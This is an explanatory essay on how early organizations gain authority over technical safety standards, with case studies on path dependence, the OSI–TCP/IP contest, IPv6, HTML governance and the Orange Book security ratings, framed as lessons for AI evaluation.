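# How Early, Credible Organizations Come to Set Technical Safety Standards, and What This Means for AI Evaluation

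## Why early organizations can become the authority

A technical safety standard is a written rule for how a product, a test or an organization should perform so that it does not harm people. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) defines standards in general as prescriptions for the behavior or characteristics of people and objects, often in technical terms, with examples ranging from bank capital to data privacy and labor rights. A mature technology usually has an obvious organization to write its rules, whether a ministry, a national standards institute, or an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but a new technology often does not.

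Suppose a company starts selling a large battery that stores solar power in people's garages, and a few of these batteries catch fire. No law mentions them. The fire service, insurers, manufacturers and a university laboratory all have views about what makes a battery safe, but none has the right to impose its view on the others. Then the laboratory publishes a test that involves driving a nail through one cell to see whether fire spreads to the next. It is the only test available, so manufacturers begin to quote their results, and a newspaper asks why one manufacturer has none. For the moment, the laboratory decides what counts as safe because it published a usable test early. Ten years later, a law may require the test, a government agency may have taken it over, or a rival may have replaced it.

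Advanced AI raised the same problem when private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research began testing models before any law named an evaluator. Economists and political scientists have explained several ways a beginning like the laboratory's can lead to lasting authority. Some have also given good reasons to doubt that it usually does.

### How advice becomes an obligation

Writing a standard is a separate job from certification, accreditation and designation. The laboratory's published test, with its pass mark, is a standard. Certification is an outside body's statement, after examining a particular battery, that it meets the standard. Accreditation is a check on the certifier's competence and impartiality, since buyers may suspect it of lacking skill or favoring the manufacturers who pay it. Designation is a government's formal act of naming the organizations whose tests or certificates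 count for legal purposes. An organization can hold a strong position in one of these jobs and have no part in the others. ISO, for example, writes standards and leaves certification to other bodies.

Most standards begin as advice and gain force when someone with leverage requires them. A legislature can cite a laboratory's nail test in a statute, making it a legal requirement. A retailer can write the test into its contracts with suppliers. A housing authority that buys ten thousand batteries and accepts only certified ones doesn't need a statute, since few manufacturers will make a separate, uncertified model for everyone else. Insurers can refuse to cover a house with an uncertified battery in the garage, which leaves the owner little real choice.

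The rules for company accounts became binding by several of these routes at once. *Standardization Cycles* (Botzem and Dobusch, 2012) traces how the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private non-profit organization, spread to more than 100 countries. The European Union made them mandatory from 2005. The World Bank required borrowing countries to write them into national law. Stock exchanges and banks imposed them by contract, even in countries whose laws did not require them. The IASB could not compel anyone itself and relied on the power of these other institutions, which raises the question of why they all chose its standards.

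### Arthur's model of adoption

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which one of two competing technologies takes the whole market, although neither is better. The paper became a founding text on path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental events keep shaping an outcome long after conditions have changed. Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, gives the numbers.

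When the model is applied to standards, companies choose one after another between standard A and standard B. Half of them value A at 10 units and B at 8, and the values are reversed for the other half. Each earlier adopter of a standard adds 0.1 to its value, perhaps because more customers recognize it or more consultants know how to apply it. The two kinds of company arrive in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever standard is worth more to it when it arrives.

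At first each company adopts the standard it prefers, so the lead of one standard over the other rises and falls at random. Suppose A reaches 80 adopters while B has 59. A company that prefers B would get 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B and 8 + 8.0 = 16.0 from A, so it adopts A. Every later company does the same, and each new adopter widens the gap. The market locks in once the lead passes 20, which is the strength of a company's preference (2 units) divided by the value of one more adopter (0.1). Beyond that point, preferences no longer affect which standard companies choose.

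The average time this takes can be calculated from the square of the lead. If the lead is *d*, the next arrival changes it to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability. The average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by an average of one with each arrival. The outcome settles when either standard leads by 21, and 21² is 441. From an even start, this takes about 440 companies on average, and each standard is equally likely to win.

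The same random walk shows how much a head start helps. If A enters the race with ten adopters, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to (10 + 21)/42, or about 74 percent. With fifteen, it is 86 percent. A small early lead therefore gives A a large advantage in a contest that can run to hundreds of adopters, though the late starter still wins about one time in four against a lead of ten.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the 1989 article, gives the general version of the algebra, which allows groups to differ in how strongly they prefer a technology. If A's supporters prefer it by 4 units and B's supporters prefer theirs by only 2, A wins about two times in three. After lock-in, a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing because the gap it would have to close keeps growing, but a large enough subsidy moves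 the entire market to that technology. Lock-in is not inevitable, because two technologies can share the market indefinitely where the gains from extra adopters level off.

The model leaves out several things that matter to real standards bodies. Adopters cannot delay their choice and do not try to predict what later adopters will do, and nobody owns or promotes either option. Arthur suspected that adding such predictions would make the market less stable, since a widespread belief that A will win gives people a reason to choose A.

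### Is lock-in ever harmful?

In Arthur's first example, little was lost because A and B were equally good. In his second, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 unit with every ten adopters, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 units with every ten. B catches up at thirty adopters and is far better at ninety. But the first company chooses A because it is worth 10 rather than 4, later companies also choose A, and B never reaches thirty adopters.

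Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accept that early choices have lasting effects but deny that they commonly lock in a worse technology. If technology B will be worth more than A in the end, its owner can sell it below cost to the first thirty customers and recover the money later. A's owner cannot afford to match that offer for long, because A creates less value to cover the losses. The worse technology survives only if someone knows that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge, and adopters consider only their immediate payoff, which Liebowitz and Margolis call very restrictive conditions.

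Liebowitz and Margolis sort claims of path dependence by the harm alleged. In the first kind, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when a person parts their hair on the left as a child and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. In the third, people could have known of a better option and could have switched to it at a cost below the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third kind a market failure, and they doubt that anyone has found a real case.

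The famous examples of early standards locking out better rivals have not held up well. Typists still use the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly despite the superiority of the Dvorak layout of the 1930s, but Puffert reports that the experiments showing a large gain for Dvorak were dubious and that ergonomic studies put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The videotape contest is even stronger evidence against the idea that the first comer wins. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, with four hours of recording time, in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, but buyers wanted to tape a whole film.

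The economic historian Paul David, who had made QWERTY famous, answered the skeptics in several works, including *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David 1999). There he calls their test circular, because they assume that if a better arrangement existed, somebody would have made money by moving to it, and then treat the fact that nobody has moved as evidence that no better arrangement exists. He also objects that they require people who suspect a bad outcome to measure the loss, but don't require people who presume a good one to calculate anything. Puffert adds that in most of the interesting cases nobody could have foreseen which path was better, so asking whether someone could have profited from fixing the mistake misses the point.

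The evidence favors skeptics of harmful lock-in when it comes to markets for consumer goods, but their argument applies poorly to safety standards. They concede that a choice can look sensible, turn out badly and then cost too much to undo. This is the usual situation with the first test for a new technology, because its designers cannot yet know which hazards will matter. The skeptics' remedy also needs an owner who can collect the gains. A certifier earns fees, but no one can charge all the people whom a better fire test saved from a house fire. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit the finding that harmful lock-in lacks empirical support to private markets, and add, "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

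### Standards bodies are not products

Many standards bodies have no competitors, unlike Betamax, which had to compete with VHS. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, published by The Regulatory Review, Büthe and Mattli use the term "focal institution" for an organization that is recognized as the single place to make a field's rules, so that whatever it issues becomes the global rule. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission, together account for 85 percent of all international standards for manufactured goods. Governments helped them gain this position by writing a preference for international private standards into the World Trade Organization treaty and many national laws, because regulators lacked the expertise and staff to write the rules themselves.

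From surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews, Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence inside international standards bodies depends on hearing about the agenda early and on a country's firms speaking with one voice. American institutions make this possible in finance and European ones in product standards, so the standards tend to favor American firms in finance and European firms in products. In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2003) also argue that whether firms become first or second movers depends partly on the fit between their national system and the international one, which is "largely accidental".

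Botzem and Dobusch distinguish two reasons people accept the rules of a body that has no power over them. The first is input legitimacy, where people accept a rule because those it affects helped to write it. The second is output legitimacy, where they accept it because it works and everybody else uses it. Wide use makes a standard more useful for coordination, which raises its acceptance and brings in more users. The body can then revise the standard from a stronger position. Over time, output legitimacy can crowd out input legitimacy, since a body with thousands of users has less need to involve them in writing the rules.

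The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) began as a federation of national professional associations. Its early standards combined different countries' rules and were too vague for banks or stock exchanges to use. They took more than 25 years to spread worldwide. In that time the organization rewrote them around the needs of investors and cut its decision-making body from more than 50 people to 14. Governments then endorsed the revised standards. After the financial crisis, critics in the European Parliament and among smaller firms complained that the IASB answered to nobody, and it accepted a new supervisory body that included public regulators. Botzem and Dobusch compare this history with that of Microsoft Windows and warn against generalizing from the pair. They chose both cases because each dominates its field, so the comparison offers little help in judging how often early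 standard-setters fail to gain authority.

Being early also has a disadvantage, which organizational researchers call the "liability of newness". Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, finds it in private standards for sustainable products. In the 1990s the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, had to explain why a private group should make rules for anyone. It responded by setting up membership categories and a general assembly and by insisting on democratic procedure. Later entrants had less to explain because people had grown used to private rule-making, and funders liked applicants who could say they were copying the Council. But the pioneers also benefited. In 2004 their umbrella organization, the ISEAL Alliance, turned the model into a code of good practice, which the founding members then used to distinguish themselves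 from newer competitors they considered less credible.

### What makes an early lead last

An early organization can become the authority partly because its standard is hard to replace once people have built around it. George Stephenson built his railways to the width of the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, 4 feet 8½ inches, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers would have preferred something wider. Changing the gauge is difficult because track and wheels must match and cannot all be replaced at once. Similarly, users of a safety standard have already invested in test equipment, paperwork and trained staff.

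Experts can be scarce as well. In David's account of QWERTY, which Puffert retells, the first touch-typing schools taught that layout, offices bought machines to suit the available typists, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. If only a few dozen people know how to run a certain kind of test, the body that employs or trained them is similarly hard to displace. Citation in law also makes a standard harder to replace, because someone must amend the statute that names it.

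Reputation is harder to measure. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that shared experience gives people expectations about one another that let them coordinate without a central authority. He also compares an organization's channels and codes of communication to long-lived machinery that is hard to replace. A regulator turns to the usual body partly because it expects everyone else to do the same.

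An organization's position and the content of its standard can become fixed separately. Stephenson's railway gauge has remained in use for well over a century after his death and needs no institution to defend it. The IASB kept its position while replacing most of what it had written. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, note that even a locked-in organization can vary what it does within limits, and they regard full path dependence as the exception among organizations. This matters for safety because a permanent body that keeps revising its tests may serve the public well, but a test that everyone still uses after the technology has changed is a hazard, whoever wrote it.

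An early organization often stays dominant for reasons other than its early start. It may have done better work. Botzem and Dobusch quote skeptics who say of Microsoft, "Good products win." It may also have had more powerful backers. Microsoft reached its first large group of users through IBM's personal computers, and Windows was the last released of five comparable windowing systems that came out for those machines in 1984 and 1985. Powerful backing can still fail, as it did when governments favored the OSI network protocols and the internet's own protocols won. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether the organization kept its position after it lost its patron or a plainly better rival arrived.

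### Five questions for every case

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, called for case studies of standards for companies and products, to inform possible standards and regulation for AI. He collected several dozen, most of which he had commissioned, and in 2024 he released an index of those he could share. He found the case studies useful but released the index without a write-up of his own conclusions. Comparing such different fields requires asking the same questions of each, and five questions cover most of what the theories above disagree about.

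1. Who came first? The first to write a rule, the first to run a test and the first to win users may be three different organizations.
2. Why did people believe them? They may have invited everyone in, produced something that worked, or borrowed the good name of a sponsor.
3. What made the standard binding? A law, a large buyer, a contract or an insurer each gives somebody different the power to drop it later.
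4. Did anyone displace them? A government can absorb an organization and keep its rules, or keep the organization and change the rules.
5. What happened to quality? This is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the standard that would have existed otherwise. The usable evidence is more modest: whether the standard caught the failures that mattered, how quickly its authors revised it when it missed one, and whether a better alternative was on offer at the time.

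## Internet protocols: working networks against an official standard

From the late 1970s to 1994, two groups of engineers promoted competing rules for connecting computers. One group worked through ISO on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), with the backing of most governments that took an interest. The other was a small community of researchers funded by the US Defense Department, whose rules, TCP/IP, already ran on a working network. The internet now runs on TCP/IP, and few people outside the field remember OSI.

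### What a protocol does

A protocol is a procedure that two computers follow so that each can interpret the other's data. When a computer in Paris sends a photograph to one in Boston, it cuts the file into small blocks, called packets, and puts the Boston computer's address on each. Machines along the way read the address and pass the packet on. The Boston computer puts the packets back in order and requests any that are missing. This works only if all the machines use the same position and length for the address and the same format for resend requests. On the internet, the Internet Protocol (IP) covers addressing and forwarding, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) covers ordering and resending.

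A network is more useful to join when it already connects more computers. A university choosing between a network of 1,000 computers and one of 50 can reach twenty times as many on the first, even if the second has better rules. Once it joins the larger network, that network becomes slightly more attractive to the next university. This is the gain from earlier adopters in Arthur's model, and it is stronger here than for most safety standards. Garage batteries that passed different laboratories' fire tests can work next door to each other, but a computer using OSI could not exchange data with one using TCP/IP without a translator between them.

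### Two groups with a common origin

In *The Internet That Wasn't* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2013), the historian Andrew Russell describes how researchers from several countries formed a working group in 1972 to agree on an international protocol. The group, chaired by the American computer scientist Vint Cerf, wanted each packet to travel independently. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated a telephone call by setting up a connection first. The group sent its proposal to the international telecommunications standards committee in 1975, and the telephone engineers who dominated that committee rejected it as risky and untested.

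Cerf resigned and joined ARPA, the Defense Department research agency that had built the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, in 1969. There he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with the agency's own contractors. Many of the others regrouped at ISO, where representatives of the British computer industry proposed a new committee in 1977.

ISO's committee held its first full meeting from 28 February to 2 March 1978, with delegates from ten countries. Its chairman, Charles Bachman, divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate committees could work on separate layers. The plan attracted large customers such as General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of incompatible machines.

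ISO's rules also gave every interested party the right to take part, and Russell blames this openness for most of the problems that followed. The computer engineers wanted independent packets and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committee included both as options, which made the standard larger and more complicated. IBM's delegates steered the discussion to suit IBM. Participants argued over whether a sentence should read "you will comply" or "you should comply".

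On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so contractors who wanted to stay connected had to adopt TCP/IP. ARPA had also paid to have TCP/IP built into the University of California's version of the Unix operating system, which many universities used. *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996), a report for federal buyers, lists the decision to fund the Unix work among the main causes of TCP/IP's growth, along with the protocol's inclusion in Sun Microsystems' software and the national network that the National Science Foundation built on it.

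### The 1985 report

By 1983 the Defense Department had made TCP its standard, while the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, was promoting the OSI equivalent, TP-4. The two agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to settle the matter. *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks*, published by the Council in February 1985, found the two protocols functionally equivalent and neither intrinsically superior. By then TCP had been running across the ARPANET for two years, and nobody had yet used TP-4 in a large operational system.

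The committee nevertheless recommended that the department adopt TP-4 alongside TCP and move toward using only TP-4. It expected the rest of the world, including NATO, to use OSI, and expected that buying commercial products instead of specially made military ones would then save 30 to 80 percent. It also warned that the department's investment in TCP networks would grow by 50 to 100 percent in the next eighteen months, and that after a few years' delay nearly all its networks would use TCP and would be very expensive to convert. A majority wanted to commit at once, but a minority wanted to see a working demonstration first.

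The committee understood lock-in well but still backed the losing protocol, TP-4, because it wrongly forecast what others would adopt. Twenty computer manufacturers had announced support for TP-4, and the committee took their announcements as a sign of what customers would soon be using, even though customers could already buy TCP/IP.

### A mandate with little to buy

Donald Latham, the responsible assistant secretary of defense, endorsed the recommendation. In August 1988 the Commerce Department published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a purchasing specification that would bind federal agencies from August 1990. Agencies would have to buy OSI products, but as History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* points out, they would not have to move every system immediately or use OSI exclusively. Latham's plan went further and would have made OSI the Defense Department's only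 mandatory protocols two years after GOSIP took effect as a federal standard.

Organizations were already adopting TCP/IP instead of OSI. In 1987 the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit set up to test and promote OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its internal network because the maker of its computers did not yet support OSI. A researcher there admitted that "it may look bad". That same year, a marketing manager at a networking company estimated that TCP/IP had five to six times as many customers and vendors as OSI. He found this odd, because well-funded organizations were promoting OSI while TCP/IP had "Dan Lynch and his answering machine". Lynch was a consultant who had begun running workshops in 1986 to teach equipment makers about TCP/IP, and 65 vendors sent people to the first.

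By 1989 OSI's own supporters were worried. One of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation, the only one he ever got at a technical conference.

The internet was also in difficulty by 1992. The designers of TCP/IP had not expected so many users, and its addressing and routing were under strain. At a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July, several leaders of the internet's standards bodies recommended considering an OSI-based replacement for IP. Hundreds of engineers protested and then removed the leaders responsible. David Clark, one of the internet's senior engineers, said that the community rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code", which became the slogan of that year. Russell's earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treats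 the phrase as a statement of political as well as technical values. He also thinks the engineers' contempt for OSI led them to dismiss useful ideas.

In October 1993 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, appointed a panel from several federal agencies to reconsider the policy. NIST's *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* conceded that fewer commercial products existed for OSI and that many agencies had invested heavily in internet systems. The panel reported in May 1994. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), it found that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs and recommended that agencies choose according to cost, existing equipment and what the market offered. NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* add a recommendation that mattered more for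 the future, to treat the internet's standards as open, voluntary, international standards. They could now satisfy federal purchasing policy on the same footing as ISO's. By January 1996, according to Mulvenna and Boland, agencies no longer had to buy OSI products.

### First in use

ISO's committee was older than the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the group of engineers that maintains the internet's protocols. The IETF first met in January 1986, nine years after the OSI work began. History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense* puts attendance at 21 people. Until 1994 OSI also had nearly all the official standing outside the US military. But TCP/IP was in use first, and with every year that OSI spent in committee, more people would have to give something up to switch.

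TCP/IP had government backing too, so its success does not show that working technology beats government backing. One part of the US government told agencies to buy OSI while other parts paid for the research, software and networks that spread TCP/IP. Russell argues that decades of this subsidy shielded TCP/IP's designers from the commercial and national rivalries that slowed OSI. The subsidy also made the protocols free, whereas companies had to buy OSI documents from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, instead blames OSI's design by committee and credits the internet's constant testing of prototype code, though he also notes that ARPA and the National Science Foundation supported the internet consistently. He sat on the 1985 committee and later entered the Internet Hall of Fame, so he is not a neutral source.

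The subsidy probably explains how TCP/IP got its lead, but it doesn't explain why the lead lasted. By 1996 the internet had about 40,000 networks and 20 million users, and commercial participants outnumbered academics at IETF meetings. The agencies were reducing their involvement by then, and the internet kept growing without their support.

### How the IETF performed once it had won

The IETF inherited its method from the early research community. Anyone may post a proposal, called an Internet Draft, and debate takes place mostly on public mailing lists. The chair of the relevant working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants, and a steering group reviews the result. "Running code" was also a formal requirement. In the 1990s, according to the Internet Architecture Board's *Internet Standards* (1994), a protocol generally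 became a full standard only after it had been used in operation and two or more independent versions had worked together. An IETF group therefore could not easily finish a standard that nobody had built, as an OSI committee could.

Once TCP/IP had won, companies had much more reason to care about what the IETF decided. The share of participants from the private sector rose from roughly 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent in 2001, and standards began to take longer. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe examined whether the growth in private-sector participation caused the slowdown.

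Standards might have slowed down because the engineering got harder. To test this, the economist Timothy Simcoe compared standards with another kind of document that IETF working groups publish, which describes an idea or an experiment without endorsing it. These documents go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder engineering caused the slowdown, both kinds of document should take longer as a group becomes more commercial, whereas if conflict over money caused it, only the standards should take longer.

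Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted between January 1993 and December 2003. He measured each group's commercial character by the share of company addresses on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Standards took an average of 774 days to reach agreement, against 595 for unendorsed documents. Each additional percentage point of company addresses added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to unendorsed documents. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, so the estimated delay is 30 × 7.8 = 234 days, or nearly eight months, per standard.

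The effect was largest for protocols close to the applications that companies sold, and small or absent for basic routing protocols. Standards from academic and non-profit authors took another three to six months, perhaps because these authors had less to offer opponents in a compromise.

The comparison assumes that nobody fights over the unendorsed documents and that authors don't move a contested standard into that category to avoid a dispute. Simcoe found signs that authors sometimes did this. When he corrected for it, the estimate rose to about 12 days per point, and when he compared documents only within the same working group, it fell to 5.4. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size is less certain.

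The study measures speed but doesn't directly measure quality. In Simcoe's theory, a committee that argues for longer may produce a better technology, because proposals improve in the meantime, or a clumsy compromise that contains something for everybody. OSI's two incompatible ways of sending packets were such a compromise. Both organizations let anyone take part, and both slowed down when participants had money at stake. OSI's delays were fatal because it was competing with TCP/IP at the time, whereas the IETF had very few competitors by the time it slowed down, so its delays did it no harm.

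### Thirty years to replace an address

The strain that provoked the revolt of 1992 came partly from internet addresses being too short. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) uses 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. In 1996 the internet's engineers defined a replacement, IPv6, which uses 128 binary digits, enough that addresses will not run out.

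*WikIPedia* (2025) reconstructs the spread of IPv6 from the 19 million IPv6 addresses that Wikipedia and its sister sites recorded beside users' edits between 2003 and 2024. IPv6 was almost nonexistent on users' devices until World IPv6 Launch Day in 2012, when large internet companies agreed to switch it on together. In 2013 it still carried only about 1 percent of internet traffic. In April 2026 the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 reached 50 percent for the first time. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the worldwide figure at 42 percent. Much of the difference arises because APNIC weights its measurements by each country's number of internet users.

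Even these figures overstate IPv6's progress, since a user who can connect over it may still need IPv4 for most websites. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) reports that 34,932 of the 100,000 most popular sites were reachable over IPv6, but only 10,308 worked fully over IPv6 alone. The other reachable sites loaded some part of the page from a server that had only an IPv4 address.

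IPv6 spread slowly because a machine with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. An early adopter therefore has to pay to run both protocols, yet can reach few machines it couldn't reach before. Operators with working IPv4 networks instead used translation devices to let a household, and later a whole neighborhood, share one address, which relieved the address shortage and removed much of the reason to switch. Newer operators with little IPv4 equipment, such as Reliance Jio's mobile network in India, often built on IPv6 from the beginning because it cost them less.

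APNIC denies that taking thirty years to reach the halfway mark is a failure, since each operator made a sensible decision about its own investment. Even if so, the result can still be bad for the internet as a whole. Operators maintain layers of translation that a single protocol would make unnecessary, and in 2023 Amazon announced that it would charge its cloud customers for IPv4 addresses. Nobody has a way to collect the savings from moving to a single protocol and use them to pay early adopters, the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on.

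In 1983, ARPA replaced the protocol of an entire network by setting a date, because it paid for the network and could disconnect anyone who ignored it. The IETF has far more influence than ARPA's engineers had then, but it has no such power. It could write a better standard within a few years, and thirty years later half of its users had not switched to it. The OSI replacement rejected in the revolt of 1992 would have needed its own long period of translation, and nobody can know whether it would have spread faster, though some engineers might say the revolt wasted the easiest moment to change.

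### How the browser makers took over HTML

The organization behind IPv6 kept control of the standard but could not get its users to switch to it. The text of HTML, the language of web pages, developed continuously, but a different organization ended up writing it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a body with hundreds of members, wrote the HTML standard in the 1990s. It then decided that HTML was finished and began work on a stricter successor, XHTML 2. According to the web design magazine A List Apart, XHTML 2 would not be compatible with existing web pages. The stricter approach also meant that one syntax error could stop a page from loading, and the web was full of errors that browsers tolerated.

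The disagreement came to a vote at a workshop in June 2004, attended by about 60 people. Ian Hickson, who worked for the browser maker Opera, proposed extending HTML so that people could build applications with it. In the straw polls recorded by the W3C (2004), his proposal lost by 11 votes to 8, and a narrower version lost by 14 to 8. A rival proposal to combine the consortium's newer formats, mainly for mobile devices, passed by 19 to 0. The consortium announced that it did not intend to put resources into extending HTML for applications.

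According to The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide*, Hickson and a few colleagues from Opera and Mozilla launched their own body on 4 June 2004, two days after the workshop. They called it the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and gave it a mailing list and a charter.

The W3C reversed course in October 2006 and announced a new group to improve HTML step by step. According to a history published by O'Reilly, one of that group's first decisions was to adopt the WHATWG's work and rename it HTML5. The W3C closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009. From 2012 the two organizations edited separate versions of HTML, so the web had two texts, each presented as the standard.

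In practice only the WHATWG's version mattered. In April 2018 the W3C prepared to approve its own version of the DOM, the standard that lets programs read and change a web page. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all objected. ZDNet's *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* reports that the document went no further and that no browser used it, although the consortium had hundreds of other members. On 28 May 2019 the W3C announced that it would stop publishing its own versions of HTML and the DOM and would endorse snapshots of the WHATWG's text instead. In June 2021 the two bodies extended the arrangement to further specifications.

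The W3C lost control of the HTML standard to the WHATWG despite having a famous founder in Tim Berners-Lee, a long head start and a far wider membership. An HTML standard has an effect only when browsers follow it, and four companies made nearly all the browsers. When those four agreed, they could change the whole web without anyone else having to act. Owners of existing websites didn't have to switch, because the WHATWG kept their old pages working. The IETF depends on thousands of network operators, and no four of them could have done the same for IPv6.

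The WHATWG also had to become more like the W3C, the body it replaced. The two began talks in December 2017, after the WHATWG had adopted a patent policy, which companies need before they can safely build on a shared standard. The W3C kept a role in gathering comments, writing tests and settling disputes.

The new arrangement clearly helps ordinary users, because the text now describes what browsers actually do. But it also lets the companies that build browsers control the rules for them, and people with other concerns, such as access for disabled users, have to persuade those companies. The 2019 agreement allows the W3C to escalate a disagreement, and if that fails, either side may end the agreement once somebody publishes a rival version. The W3C published a rival version in 2018, and the browser makers ignored it.

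## Computer security ratings: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In August 1983, the US Defense Department published the first government criteria for rating the security of computer systems. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* soon became known as the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. The department paid for most computer security research, employed or funded many of the leading experts, and bought many computers. Few early standard-setters have had so many advantages, yet the international Common Criteria had replaced the Orange Book by the end of the 1990s.

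### Why the department began rating products

In the 1960s, military agencies used locked vaults to house computers that handled secrets. Newer machines let many people with different security clearances work at once from distant terminals. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to plan its occasional classified flights on machines that uncleared staff also used. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a Defense Department task force had already concluded that no existing technology could make such sharing safe.

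The department sometimes tested a system by paying a "tiger team" to break into it. Marvin Schaefer, who became chief scientist of the department's evaluation center in 1982, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What Was the Question?* that these teams always seemed to succeed. Vendors patched the flaws, but the patches generally introduced new ones. When a team failed, the vendor advertised the result, but a new team could usually get in within a couple of weeks. A failed attack reflected the limits of the attackers' time and imagination, so researchers wanted evaluators to examine a system's design as well.

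The Defense Department first tried to have secure systems built to order. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the plan so that computer companies would build secure products for general sale and the government would rate them. *New vistas on info-system security* describes the bargain of late 1980, in which industry would invest its own money and the government would do the testing. Walker considered putting the evaluators in the civilian National Bureau of Standards, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, threatened to go to the President to stop him. The evaluation center opened inside the NSA in 1981.

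### The classes from D to A1

The authors disagreed about whether to have a single scale. One proposal, from the research contractor MITRE, would have let each developer choose suitable requirements from a menu. Roger Schell, the center's deputy director, objected that procurement officers knew how to specify purchases but could not compare technical designs, so they needed a short scale on which a higher rating was always better. Schell won, and Schaefer says a colleague modeled the labels on bond ratings so that nobody could later add an easier class at the bottom of a division.

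The table shows the classes, the systems the drafters had in mind for each, and the number of evaluations completed. The counts are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main addition | Drafters' example | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to reach a higher class | None | Not listed |
| C1 | Separates users from each other's data | Unix | 1 |
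| C2 | Makes each user individually accountable | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Labels data by secrecy and enforces rules users cannot override | An older mainframe system with labels added | 28 |
| B2 | Formal security policy and a carefully structured design | Multics, a time-sharing system | 6 |
| B3 | Small protected core that checks every access | A planned redesign of Multics | 5 |
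| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design fits the policy | Honeywell's SCOMP | 4 |

Donald Latham, the official who endorsed the OSI protocols, signed the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the edition that made the book a military standard. It required a class B1 system first to do everything a C2 system did. The system had to make users identify themselves, keep a protected log of actions such as opening and deleting files, let an owner share a file with one named person and nobody else, and erase or block leftover data before giving storage space to another user.

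B1 then added a label to every user, program and file, consisting of a level (such as Secret) and a set of categories (such as particular projects). If a program has level *L* and categories *C*, and a file has level *M* and categories *D*, the rules are:

- The program may read the file only if *L* ≥ *M* and *C* includes all of *D*.
- The program may write to the file only if *L* ≤ *M* and *D* includes all of *C*.

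The second rule guards against hostile programs hidden in ordinary software. Suppose a general logged in at Top Secret runs a game that secretly tries to copy war plans into a public file. The game inherits the general's Top Secret level, so it can read the plans, but the system will not let it write to anything lower. The rule also stops the general from writing an unclassified memo while logged in at Top Secret. File owners could not waive these rules, so the Orange Book called them mandatory controls.

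Evaluators of a B1 product also had to analyze its design documents, source code and compiled code. The vendor had to fix every flaw they found and have the product retested. The center's staff nevertheless called B1 "training wheels", according to Lipner. They expected vendors to start there and move up to the classes suitable for systems shared by cleared and uncleared users.

### Evaluators and vendors

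Staff from the NSA and a small group of federally funded research organizations carried out the evaluations. They charged nothing, but the vendor had to pay for travel, evaluator training and documentation.

Even vendors who had helped shape the Orange Book could misjudge how it would apply to their products. A draft had named IBM's security add-on, RACF, as a likely C2 product. RACF received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from storage before reuse. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. A competitor's product that did clear old data received a C2 at about the same time.

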